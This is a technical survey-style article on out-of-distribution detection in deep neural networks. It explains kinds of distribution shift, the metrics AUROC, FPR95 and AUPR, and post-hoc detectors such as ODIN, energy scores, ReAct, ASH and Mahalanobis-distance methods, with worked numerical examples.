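# Out-of-distribution detection in deep neural networks and its reliability

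## What counts as out of distribution, and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It is needed because a neural network gives an answer for any input it receives. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence, because it has no option for "neither".

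The confidence comes from the last step of the computation. An image passes through a stack of layers, and the activations of an inner layer, usually the last before the output, form its feature vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the image. From the feature vector the network computes one number for each class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

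$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities always add up to one. Suppose a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, gives a clear photograph of a cat logits of 8 for cat and 5 for dog. Softmax then gives cat a probability of about 95%. A photograph of an airplane might produce logits of −2 and −5, which are weak evidence for either animal, but softmax would still give cat about 95% because it depends only on the difference between the logits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed much of this overconfidence to the exponential function in softmax, since a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities substantially. When they fed random noise to a network trained to classify handwritten digits, it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%.

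For each input $x$, a detector computes a score $S(x)$, where a higher score means a more novel input, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. The score can come from the softmax probabilities (the simplest choice is the largest probability with its sign reversed), the logits or the feature vector. Researchers call a detector post-hoc if it computes its score from an already trained network without changing it. Whatever the threshold, a detector can make two kinds of mistake. It raises a false alarm when it flags a familiar kind of input, and it makes a miss when it fails to flag an unfamiliar one.

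### Kinds of shift

Here, a distribution is the random process that produces inputs and their correct labels. Inputs from the process that produced the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other process are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), divides differences between distributions into two broad types. Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from the training data, such as airplanes. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred.

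Most work on detection aims only at semantic shift. The cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label for the airplane, but "dog" is still correct for the blurred dog, and the classifier's makers would usually prefer that answer to a refusal. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want a model to decline any input that departs from its training data, whatever the label. Usage is still not settled. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve the term OOD for new classes, while others extend it to changes of style or domain. Safety engineers sometimes define it differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats as OOD anything outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the engineers make their safety claims. A foggy street would then be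 OOD for a car whose engineers had excluded fog, even if every object in the street were familiar.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the relation between inputs and labels can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. A detector that looks only at inputs cannot detect this change. For example, if doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, the scans look the same as before, but some of the old diagnoses are now wrong.

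OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a wolf would be near-OOD and a page of handwritten digits far-OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a broad benchmark for comparing detectors, includes both groups. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied classes and no such obvious division, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet-1K therefore largely means "hard for the detectors of 2023", so worse performance on that group is expected from how it was chosen.

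### Novel, rare or wrong

People use detectors to judge whether an input comes from another distribution, whether it is rare, or whether the network will get it wrong, often without separating these three questions.

How rare an input is does not determine whether it is OOD. A hairless cat is rare among photographs of cats, but it is still a cat and may well belong to the training distribution. Rabbits are OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier, but they could make up half of the uploads if rabbit owners start using its app. Outlier detection, as Yang and colleagues describe it, deals with rarity by examining a whole collection at once and picking out the members that differ markedly from the majority. An OOD detector instead compares later inputs with a reference fixed in advance by the training data, however common those inputs turn out to be.

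Whether an input is OOD is also a separate question from whether the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier will be wrong about the airplane, but it will also mistake some ordinary cats for dogs, and it may get most blurred dogs right. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting errors and detecting OOD inputs as two problems, although they tried the same score on both. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also separate the two, and call predicting errors on ID inputs misclassification detection. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that this distinction is lost in practice, because researchers commonly justify OOD detection by the need to catch a classifier's mistakes, then test whether the score agrees with outlier labels that were assigned without looking at the classifier.

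How much this matters depends on the shift. With new classes, every undetected OOD input produces an error, so the outlier label is a fair stand-in for part of the problem, though it doesn't cover errors on ID inputs. With covariate shift, outliers and classification errors may not overlap at all. If blurred images are labeled as outliers, a detector that flags every blurred dog matches the labels perfectly, but it is a nuisance if the classifier was naming those dogs correctly.

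### A formal definition

Zhang and colleagues found that earlier papers, including the seminal ones, had never defined OOD data mathematically, and they proposed a definition. A distribution $D_{\text{OOD}}$ is OOD with respect to $D_{\text{ID}}$ if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $R$ of input–label pairs such that

$$P_{\text{OOD}}(R) > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{ID}}(R) < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } \epsilon > 0.$$

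A probability smaller than every positive number is zero, so for any $\delta$ below 1, some region contains more than a share $\delta$ of the OOD distribution and none of the ID distribution. In effect, the two distributions do not overlap. This is a strict requirement. Two bell curves always overlap a little, so neither would count as OOD with respect to the other, however far apart their centers are.

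The definition concerns pairs of input and label, whereas a detector sees only the input. If two collections contained identical photographs with different labels, one would be OOD relative to the other, but no detector could tell them apart. The definition also leaves open which distribution a finite set of training images represents. If that distribution contains only sharp photographs, blurred photographs of dogs have zero probability under it and are OOD by the definition. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless count them as ID because "dog" is a known label. Their benchmark uses the list of classes to decide what is OOD, not the densities in the definition. The definition also doesn't include degrees, so the distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD needs some other basis.

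They also formally define the quantity a detector should minimize, called open space risk. It is the fraction of accepted inputs that are OOD, with in-distribution and OOD data weighted equally. Open space risk alone would be a poor guide, because a detector could reduce it to zero by accepting only a small group of very typical cats. Zhang and colleagues report more familiar metrics.

### AUROC and FPR95

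The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ID input. It is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for random guessing.

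AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, so it can be high even when the score's raw values are misleading. For example, the digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise tended to be even more confident about real digits, so Hendrycks and Gimpel could still separate the two with an AUROC of 90%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The name stands for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate". This definition treats ID as the positive class, but many papers treat OOD as positive. In those papers, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two numbers describe different points on the same curve, so the choice of convention affects FPR95 but not AUROC. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID as positive, while its successor, version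 1.5, treats OOD as positive. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports a metric as FNR@95 and explains that an earlier paper had called the same quantity FPR@95. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found that both conventions are common and that some papers do not state which one they use.

The reading with ID as positive has a practical advantage because its threshold depends only on ID data. An engineer usually has plenty of ID examples but cannot know what OOD inputs will turn up. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how unevenly such a threshold can perform across OOD datasets. They applied ODIN, a detector that works from adjusted softmax probabilities, to a CIFAR-10 network and fixed the false-alarm rate at 5%. ODIN then missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs,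 11.4% of a set of scenes and 50.9% of a set of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%, at the top of the band that Hendrycks and Gimpel had tentatively labeled "good". Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also used a further OOD dataset to help choose a lower threshold, which cut the missed house numbers to 17.0% but raised false alarms to 19.6%.

### When OOD inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how often OOD inputs occur, but the usefulness of a flag depends heavily on it. Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them OOD, and the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and misses 60% of OOD inputs.

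| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| OOD inputs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 5,035 | 94,965 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,035 flags, 40 (0.8%) are correct. A reviewer would see about 125 false alarms for each real OOD input. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct at the same threshold.

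Catching more of the OOD inputs barely raises the share of flags that are right. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 2% of its flags would be right, because it would still flag 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. For half of its flags to be right while it catches 40 OOD inputs, it could raise only 40 false alarms, so its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.04%.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) writes this base rate into its model of the problem: test inputs come from a mixture in which each one is OOD with probability $\alpha$. If $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $m$ the miss rate, the share of flags that are right is

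$$\frac{\alpha(1-m)}{\alpha(1-m) + (1-\alpha)f}.$$

Because of this difficulty, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported AUPR, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged inputs that are OOD) against the share of OOD inputs caught. AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set. In a test on digits where 80% of the inputs were OOD, AUROC was 91% and AUPR 98%. In a test on news stories where 4.5% were OOD, AUROC was 92% and AUPR only 56%. The tasks differ, so the proportion of OOD inputs may not explain the whole gap. Still, a high AUPR on a test set made up mostly of OOD inputs does not mean the detector will have a high AUPR in a deployment where they are rare.

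### Origins of the field

Classifiers that can decline to answer predate deep learning, and Yang and colleagues trace them to work on simpler models such as support vector machines. Current research took shape in 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues considered a model that is trained on one distribution, $p_0$, and then used on another, $p^*$. They wanted the model to perform well often on $p^*$ and to recognize when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or call for human help. One of their examples is an office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. They were wary of methods that assume pure covariate shift, because the assumption is untestable, so a failure could go unnoticed.

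They asked for a warning of error. Later that year, Hendrycks and Gimpel supplied a baseline for detecting both errors and novelty, and tested it on images, text and speech. On the digit classifier, the same softmax score detected errors better than novelty, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97% but digits from printed letters with only 85%. Not all their outliers belonged to new classes. For a network that judged whether film reviews were favorable, some outliers were snippets by professional critics, to which the same two labels apply.

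Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017. Methods multiplied quickly after that, but researchers were slower to agree on what they were for. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) objected that nobody could tell whether the methods were dependable without a standard problem definition or thorough testing. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found that neighboring research communities were still working on much the same problem in isolation. The OpenOOD benchmarks were an attempt to evaluate the methods consistently. New test sets continue to appear, including *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which draws on ImageNet's own validation images.

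Large pretrained models have since made the definition unclear again. Lu and colleagues put them in a separate category, partly because the meaning of OOD is changing with them. Few classes can confidently be called new to a model trained on much of the internet, and outsiders often cannot inspect its training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, deals with closed models by treating a drop in performance as the sign of OOD data. This makes the term usable when the training set is secret, but the benchmark cannot then show that novel inputs cause errors, because it uses errors to identify novelty.

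## Scores read from the classifier's output

The simplest post-hoc detectors use the softmax probabilities or the logits. A classifier produces these anyway, so most of the scores need almost no extra computation. Later methods also adjust the feature vector just before the network turns it into logits. In the formulas below, a higher score still means a more novel input, although many papers reverse the sign.

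### Maximum softmax probability

The baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed uses only the largest softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k$$

The rationale for using a classifier's top probability as an OOD score is empirical. This probability tends to be lower for OOD inputs and misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones.

The score worked well on images. Its AUROC was 95% for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenes, and 91% when the photographs came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Results on language varied more. AUROC was 75% for a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics and tested on five others. For a network trained to tag parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, it was 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper prose. The network gave the words in the weblogs an average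 top probability of 93%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise from places such as airports and restaurants to clean speech recordings. The noise more than doubled the errors of a network that transcribed speech sounds, and the softmax score detected the noisy recordings with an AUROC of at least 98%. A second network had an error rate of 29.7% overall and 30.4% on distorted recordings, and its AUROC ranged from 68% to 94% depending on the noise. Both networks had trained on clean speech, so the noise was new to both, but the score worked much better on the network whose errors more than doubled.

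Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the top probability "viewed in isolation can be misleading". Their digit classifier and their CIFAR-100 classifier both gave random noise a high top probability. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, it averaged 77%, even though the total probability was divided among a hundred classes.

### Temperature and input perturbation

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score but made two changes before computing it. Their detector, ODIN, first divides every logit by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

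$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax has $T=1$, while ODIN uses a much larger value, such as 1,000. To see why this can help, suppose a classifier with the classes dog, cat, car and truck gives a photograph of a dog the logits (10, 8, 0, 0), because dogs look somewhat like cats and nothing like vehicles. It gives an OOD image the logits (5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). At $T=1$ the OOD image has the higher top probability, 92% against 88%, because the dog photograph's high cat logit reduces the probability of "dog". At $T=10$ the dog photograph has the higher top probability, 39% against 32%.

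When $T$ is large, the top probability depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which is 7.3 for the dog and 3.5 for the OOD image. Liang and colleagues found that ID images also had larger average gaps than OOD images in a real network. But the remaining logits of ID images were more spread out, and at low temperatures this spread brings their scores closer to those of OOD images.

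ODIN also alters the image slightly:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the top probability. ODIN changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction, runs the altered image through the network and uses the resulting top probability as the score. Liang and colleagues found that, among images with the same initial top probability, ID images tended to have larger gradients, so the same small change raises their top probability more.

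Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images, and tested on the rest. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but a deployed detector will meet kinds of input that its engineers have no samples of. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) modified the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it needs no OOD data.

ODIN's benefit also depended on how different the OOD images were from the training images. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. ODIN cut misses from 72.9% to 22.7% on cropped Tiny ImageNet images, but only from 84.1% to 81.1% on images from the other 20 CIFAR-100 classes.

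### Maximum logit

Softmax has a further problem when many classes look alike. A network trained on ImageNet may recognize a dog easily but be unsure of the breed, so it divides the probability among several breeds. The low top probability then makes an ordinary dog look novel. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit instead:

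$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = -\max_k z_k$$

Inputs can be scored by their largest logit instead of their largest softmax probability. This helps when classes are similar, such as dog breeds, because a high logit for one breed does not lower the logit for another. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the change raised average AUROC only from 90.1% to 90.2%. With Places365, which has 365 scene classes, as the ID data, the gain was more than ten percentage points on two of five OOD datasets. With ImageNet, the largest gain was seven points.

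The maximum logit also suits networks that can give an image several labels, such as "person" and "bicycle". These networks make a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, so their probabilities don't have to add up to one. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to such a network, AUROC was 19.6 points lower than with the maximum logit.

### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined all the logits into one number, which they called the energy:

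$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Energy itself serves as the novelty score. Consider two inputs to a classifier with three classes:

| Logits | Top probability | Largest logit | Energy at $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 1) | 0.997 | 8 | −8.0 |
| (2, −4, −5) | 0.997 | 2 | −2.0 |

Each logit in the second row is 6 lower than the one above it. The gaps between the logits are the same in both rows, so softmax gives both inputs the same top probability at any temperature. The second input counts as more novel under both the maximum logit and the energy. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

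They also derive an identity that relates the scores at $T=1$:

$$\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k z_k$$

ID inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit than OOD inputs, so adding the two scores cancels much of the difference between the groups. The sum is about −0.003 in both rows of the table.

Energy at $T=1$ is close to the negative of the maximum logit, but high logits for other classes lower it further. If ten dog breeds tie with a logit of 8 and every other logit is far lower, the top softmax probability is 10% and the energy is about −10.3. If only one breed has a logit of 8, the energy is about −8. Since lower energy indicates a more familiar input, uncertainty between known classes makes an input look more familiar under the energy score but more novel under the softmax score.

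Unlike ODIN, energy works best at a low temperature, and Liu and colleagues recommend $T=1$. As $T$ grows, the energy approaches the negative average logit, plus a constant that is the same for every input. The average can hide a strong response to one class among weak responses to the rest. In the multi-label tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, the average logit had an AUROC of only 48% on one dataset and 56% on another.

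### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues claim that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that high energy means an unlikely input. It is possible to define a density from any energy function, provided the integral below is finite:

$$p_E(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{\int e^{-E(x')/T}\,dx'}$$

Low energy then means high density by definition. This density is informative about real images only if $p_E$ resembles the distribution that produced the training images, an assumption that ordinary training doesn't enforce. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding any function $c(x)$ to all the logits leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged but lowers the energy of each input by $c(x)$. Two classifiers can therefore fit the labels equally well but rank inputs by energy in completely different orders.

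Liu and colleagues base their argument on training, where the loss raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Since energy depends mostly on the largest logit, it should fall for training images overall. This makes low energy on ID images plausible, but it doesn't establish that energy falls furthest where images are most common, or that it stays high for OOD images, which pass through the same weights.

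Even an accurate density might not make a good detector. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained to estimate density can assign high likelihood to OOD images. Their comparison includes JEM, which was trained on the joint distribution of images and labels. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and images of house numbers as the OOD data, JEM's likelihood had an AUROC of 67%, compared with 89% for its softmax score and 91% for the energy of an ordinary classifier.

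The case for the energy score is therefore mainly empirical, and the size of its advantage depends on the metric. On average across six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10, the energy score missed 33% of OOD inputs, compared with 51% for the softmax score, but it raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. AUROC fell on the texture and house-number datasets.

### ReAct: clipping large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, looked for the source of overconfidence in the feature vector. In a network trained on ImageNet, ID images produced a similar average activation in every unit of the last layer before the logits. OOD images produced very high activations in a few units, which could push up the logits. ReAct limits each activation $h_i$ to a maximum value $c$:

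$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

$c$ is usually the 90th percentile of activations on ID data, which was 1.0 for this network. ReAct would clip the activations (0.2, 0.9, 0.6, 5.0) to (0.2, 0.9, 0.6, 1.0). If the last unit has a weight of 1.5 for the class "dog", its contribution to the dog logit drops from 7.5 to 1.5. The network computes its logits from the clipped vector, and the detector computes the energy from those logits. OOD inputs usually lose more activation than ID inputs because more of their total activation lies above $c$.

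The limit has to be low enough to remove the spikes but high enough to keep what the network uses to recognize familiar images. On ImageNet, clipping at the 90th percentile reduced average misses from 58% to 31%, but clipping at the 65th raised them to 75%. Clipping at the 90th percentile also lowered classification accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. An engineer can avoid this loss by using the unclipped activations to label any input that the detector accepts.

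Sun and colleagues traced the spikes partly to batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages and variances measured on the training data. These statistics are wrong for OOD images, and the spikes disappeared when the team used statistics from a batch of OOD images instead. However, networks with other kinds of normalization also had irregular activations on OOD data, and ReAct improved detection there too, so batch normalization cannot be the only cause.

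Sun and colleagues' mathematical analysis also illustrates the problem with the density claim. It assumes that the weights leading to each class add up to a positive number, which can be ensured by adding the same constant to every weight. This raises all of an input's logits equally, so the original classifier's probabilities stay the same, but the energy changes by an amount that depends on the input's total activation. They found that this adjustment, combined with ReAct, improved detection.

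### ASH: pruning and rescaling

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced ASH, which removes most of the smaller activations where ReAct limits the largest. For each input, its most developed version, ASH-S, works as follows:

1. Add up all the activations to get $s_1$.
2. Find the activation at a chosen percentile, such as the 90th, and set everything below it to zero.
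3. Add up the remaining activations to get $s_2$.
4. Multiply the remaining activations by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, then compute the logits and the energy.

A simpler version, ASH-P, only prunes. Another, ASH-B, sets all the remaining activations to the same value, chosen so that they sum to $s_1$.

In ASH-S, the multiplication matters more than the pruning. Suppose an ID input and an OOD input both have activations that add up to 100. The OOD input's activity is concentrated in a few units, so 60 remains after pruning, compared with 40 for the ID input. Pruning alone makes the OOD input look more familiar. ASH-S then multiplies the ID activations by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.2, which raises their total to 487. It multiplies the OOD activations by $e^{1.67}$, or about 5.3, which raises their total to only 318.

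*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) gives this explanation in general form. Its method, SCALE, uses pruning only to calculate the multiplier, then applies that multiplier to all the original activations. The explanation requires OOD activations to be more concentrated than ID activations, which is not always the case. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that on three of four benchmarks, pruning separated ID from OOD data better than scaling did over a broad range of percentiles. ASH needs no statistics from the training data, but it still requires choosing a percentile, and the same paper argues that ASH and SCALE rely heavily on auxiliary OOD data.

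### Recent methods

Much of the recent work adapts the scaling to each input. *AdaSCALE* (2025) replaces the fixed percentile in ASH and SCALE with one that depends on how stable the input's activations are. According to *DAVIS* (2026), AdaSCALE changes some pixels slightly and measures how far the strongest activations move. They tend to move more for OOD images, so an input with a large shift receives weaker scaling. In ODIN, small pixel changes affect ID images more. These observations can both be true because ODIN measures a different effect. It changes the pixels to raise the top probability, then uses that probability as its score.

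*AdaSCALE* reports state-of-the-art results across ten network architectures and three datasets, but no method is best on every network. *DAVIS* proposes a competing method based on dominant activations and their variance. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, that method missed 15.6% of OOD images when combined with DICE, which removes some of the network's weights, while AdaSCALE missed 39.1%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AdaSCALE did better by 4.5 percentage points. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already noted that many detectors perform worse when moved to another architecture. Their alternative rescales the logits and needs no access to training data.

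Other methods correct the energy score itself. *Catalyst* (2026) multiplies it by a scaling factor and reports less overlap between ID and OOD scores. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes receive high logits on ID data even when the evidence for them is no stronger. It subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy, then combines the result with two other signals. The subtraction removes fixed differences between classes but not the arbitrary term $c(x)$, which can vary from one input to the next.

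Scores that depend only on the logits also miss information the final layer discards. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the feature vector can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. *CORE* (2026) found logit-based scores to be the most consistent across architectures in its benchmarks, but these scores cannot detect an OOD input that produces confident logits. *CORE* therefore adds a second score, computed from the part of the feature vector that does not affect the logits.

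## Distances in feature space

A detector can also score the feature vector itself, before the final layer discards part of it. A familiar input should produce a feature vector close to those of the training examples. These detectors differ mainly in how they measure closeness.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The best-known version comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Let $h(x)$ be the feature vector of input $x$. The detector averages the feature vectors of each class $k$ to get a class mean $\mu_k$. It then measures how features vary around these means, pooling all $N$ training examples into one covariance matrix:

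$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} \big(h(x_i)-\mu_k\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_k\big)^\top$$

The score is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k d_k(x), \qquad d_k(x) = \big(h(x)-\mu_k\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\mu_k\big)$$

Suppose a network has two features that, within each class, are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from a class mean at (0, 0), but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. A displacement of 2 is one standard deviation for the first feature but four for the second, so (0, 2) looks much more novel. If another class has its mean at (0, 3), the score for (0, 2) drops from 16 to $1^2/0.25 = 4$, because the score uses the nearest class mean.

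Real features are correlated, so the detector does the same calculation along rotated axes:

$$d_k(x) = \sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the displacement from the class mean along axis $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training features along that axis.

### The Gaussian assumption

The score has a probabilistic meaning if the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$. The log density of an input under class $k$ is then a constant minus $d_k(x)/2$, so the smallest distance corresponds to the highest density.

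Lee and colleagues justified the assumption by a link to softmax. If the Gaussian model holds and $\pi_k$ is the share of inputs in class $k$, Bayes' rule gives the log probability of each class, up to a constant that is the same for all classes:

$$\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \;-\; \tfrac12 \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k \;+\; \log \pi_k \;-\; \tfrac12 h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$$

The first three terms have the form of an ordinary logit, a weighted sum of features plus a constant. The last term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. It is an example of the $c(x)$ that classifier training leaves arbitrary. The Mahalanobis score keeps it and estimates it from the training features.

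Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are not Gaussian, so its success does not show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also found empirically that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as softmax. This suggests that the class means are in sensible places, but it is weaker evidence about the outer edges of each class, where a detector has to set its threshold.

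### Input perturbation and multiple layers

The original method had two more steps. Like ODIN, it changes every pixel slightly, but in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean. It also computes a distance at several layers of the network, each with its own means and covariance, and adds them up with weights $\alpha_\ell$:

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, S_\ell(\tilde{x}_\ell)$$

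Here $\tilde{x}_\ell$ is the image after the perturbation for layer $\ell$. A logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, learns the weights from examples of ID and OOD images.

Perturbation and the use of multiple layers account for most of the reported advantage. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, the plain distance missed 45% of OOD images, compared with 68% for the softmax score and 13% for ODIN. Adding perturbation alone reduced the misses to 8%, adding multiple layers alone reduced them to 9%, and adding both reduced them to 4%.

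Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they tested it on. They also tried tuning it on adversarial images instead, which are ID images with small pixel changes designed to fool the classifier. This often made little difference, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house-number images the detector missed rose from 8% to 58%.

Most later work uses only the last layer before the logits. Adding lower layers can worsen detection. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that it reduced the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 87% to 56% on an ImageNet network.

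### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score adds up contributions from every axis, including those that don't help detect novelty. If the Gaussian model is right, each axis contributes 1 on average for an ID input. The total from 500 uninformative axes then averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. An input that is four standard deviations from the mean on one informative axis gets only 16 from that axis, which is hard to distinguish from the variation in the other 500.

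Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. OOD images were farther from the class means than ID images along the 120 axes with the largest variance. Along the remaining axes, ID and OOD images were about equally far away, but these axes made up a large part of the Mahalanobis score.

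Their remedy fits another Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring class labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_k \big[d_k(x) - d_0(x)\big]$$

Here $d_0$ uses the overall mean and covariance. Along an axis where the classes do not differ, $d_k$ and $d_0$ are nearly equal, so they largely cancel. On the CIFAR-100 network, the change raised AUROC from 75% to 81%.

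The subtraction can also cancel useful evidence. For example, the two features from before have variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. If two equally common classes have means at (−6, 0) and (6, 0), the overall variances are 40 and 0.25, because the distance between the means adds 36 to the variance of the first feature.

| Point | Position | Mahalanobis score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
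| (6, 0) | at a class mean | 0 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | midway between the classes | 9 | 9 |
| (6, 2) | displaced along the second feature | 16 | −0.9 |

The relative score detects the point midway between the classes but gives the point (6, 2) the same score as a class mean. It therefore suits OOD inputs that differ from the known classes in the ways those classes differ from each other. Near-OOD inputs, such as a new animal among known animals, plausibly differ in this way, but a corrupted image is less likely to.

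The benefit of the relative distance also depends on training. With a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset but not yet fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 67% and the relative distance 80%. After fine-tuning, the plain distance reached 94% and the relative distance 93%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative features. On a network for genomic sequences, however, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66% to 53% as training continued, even though test accuracy rose. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance and reports better near-OOD detection with both distances.

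### Mahalanobis++

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced another fault to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, their lengths would all be close to one value. In a SwinV2 network, a type of vision transformer, lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Variance also differed widely between classes, so a single covariance could not fit them all.

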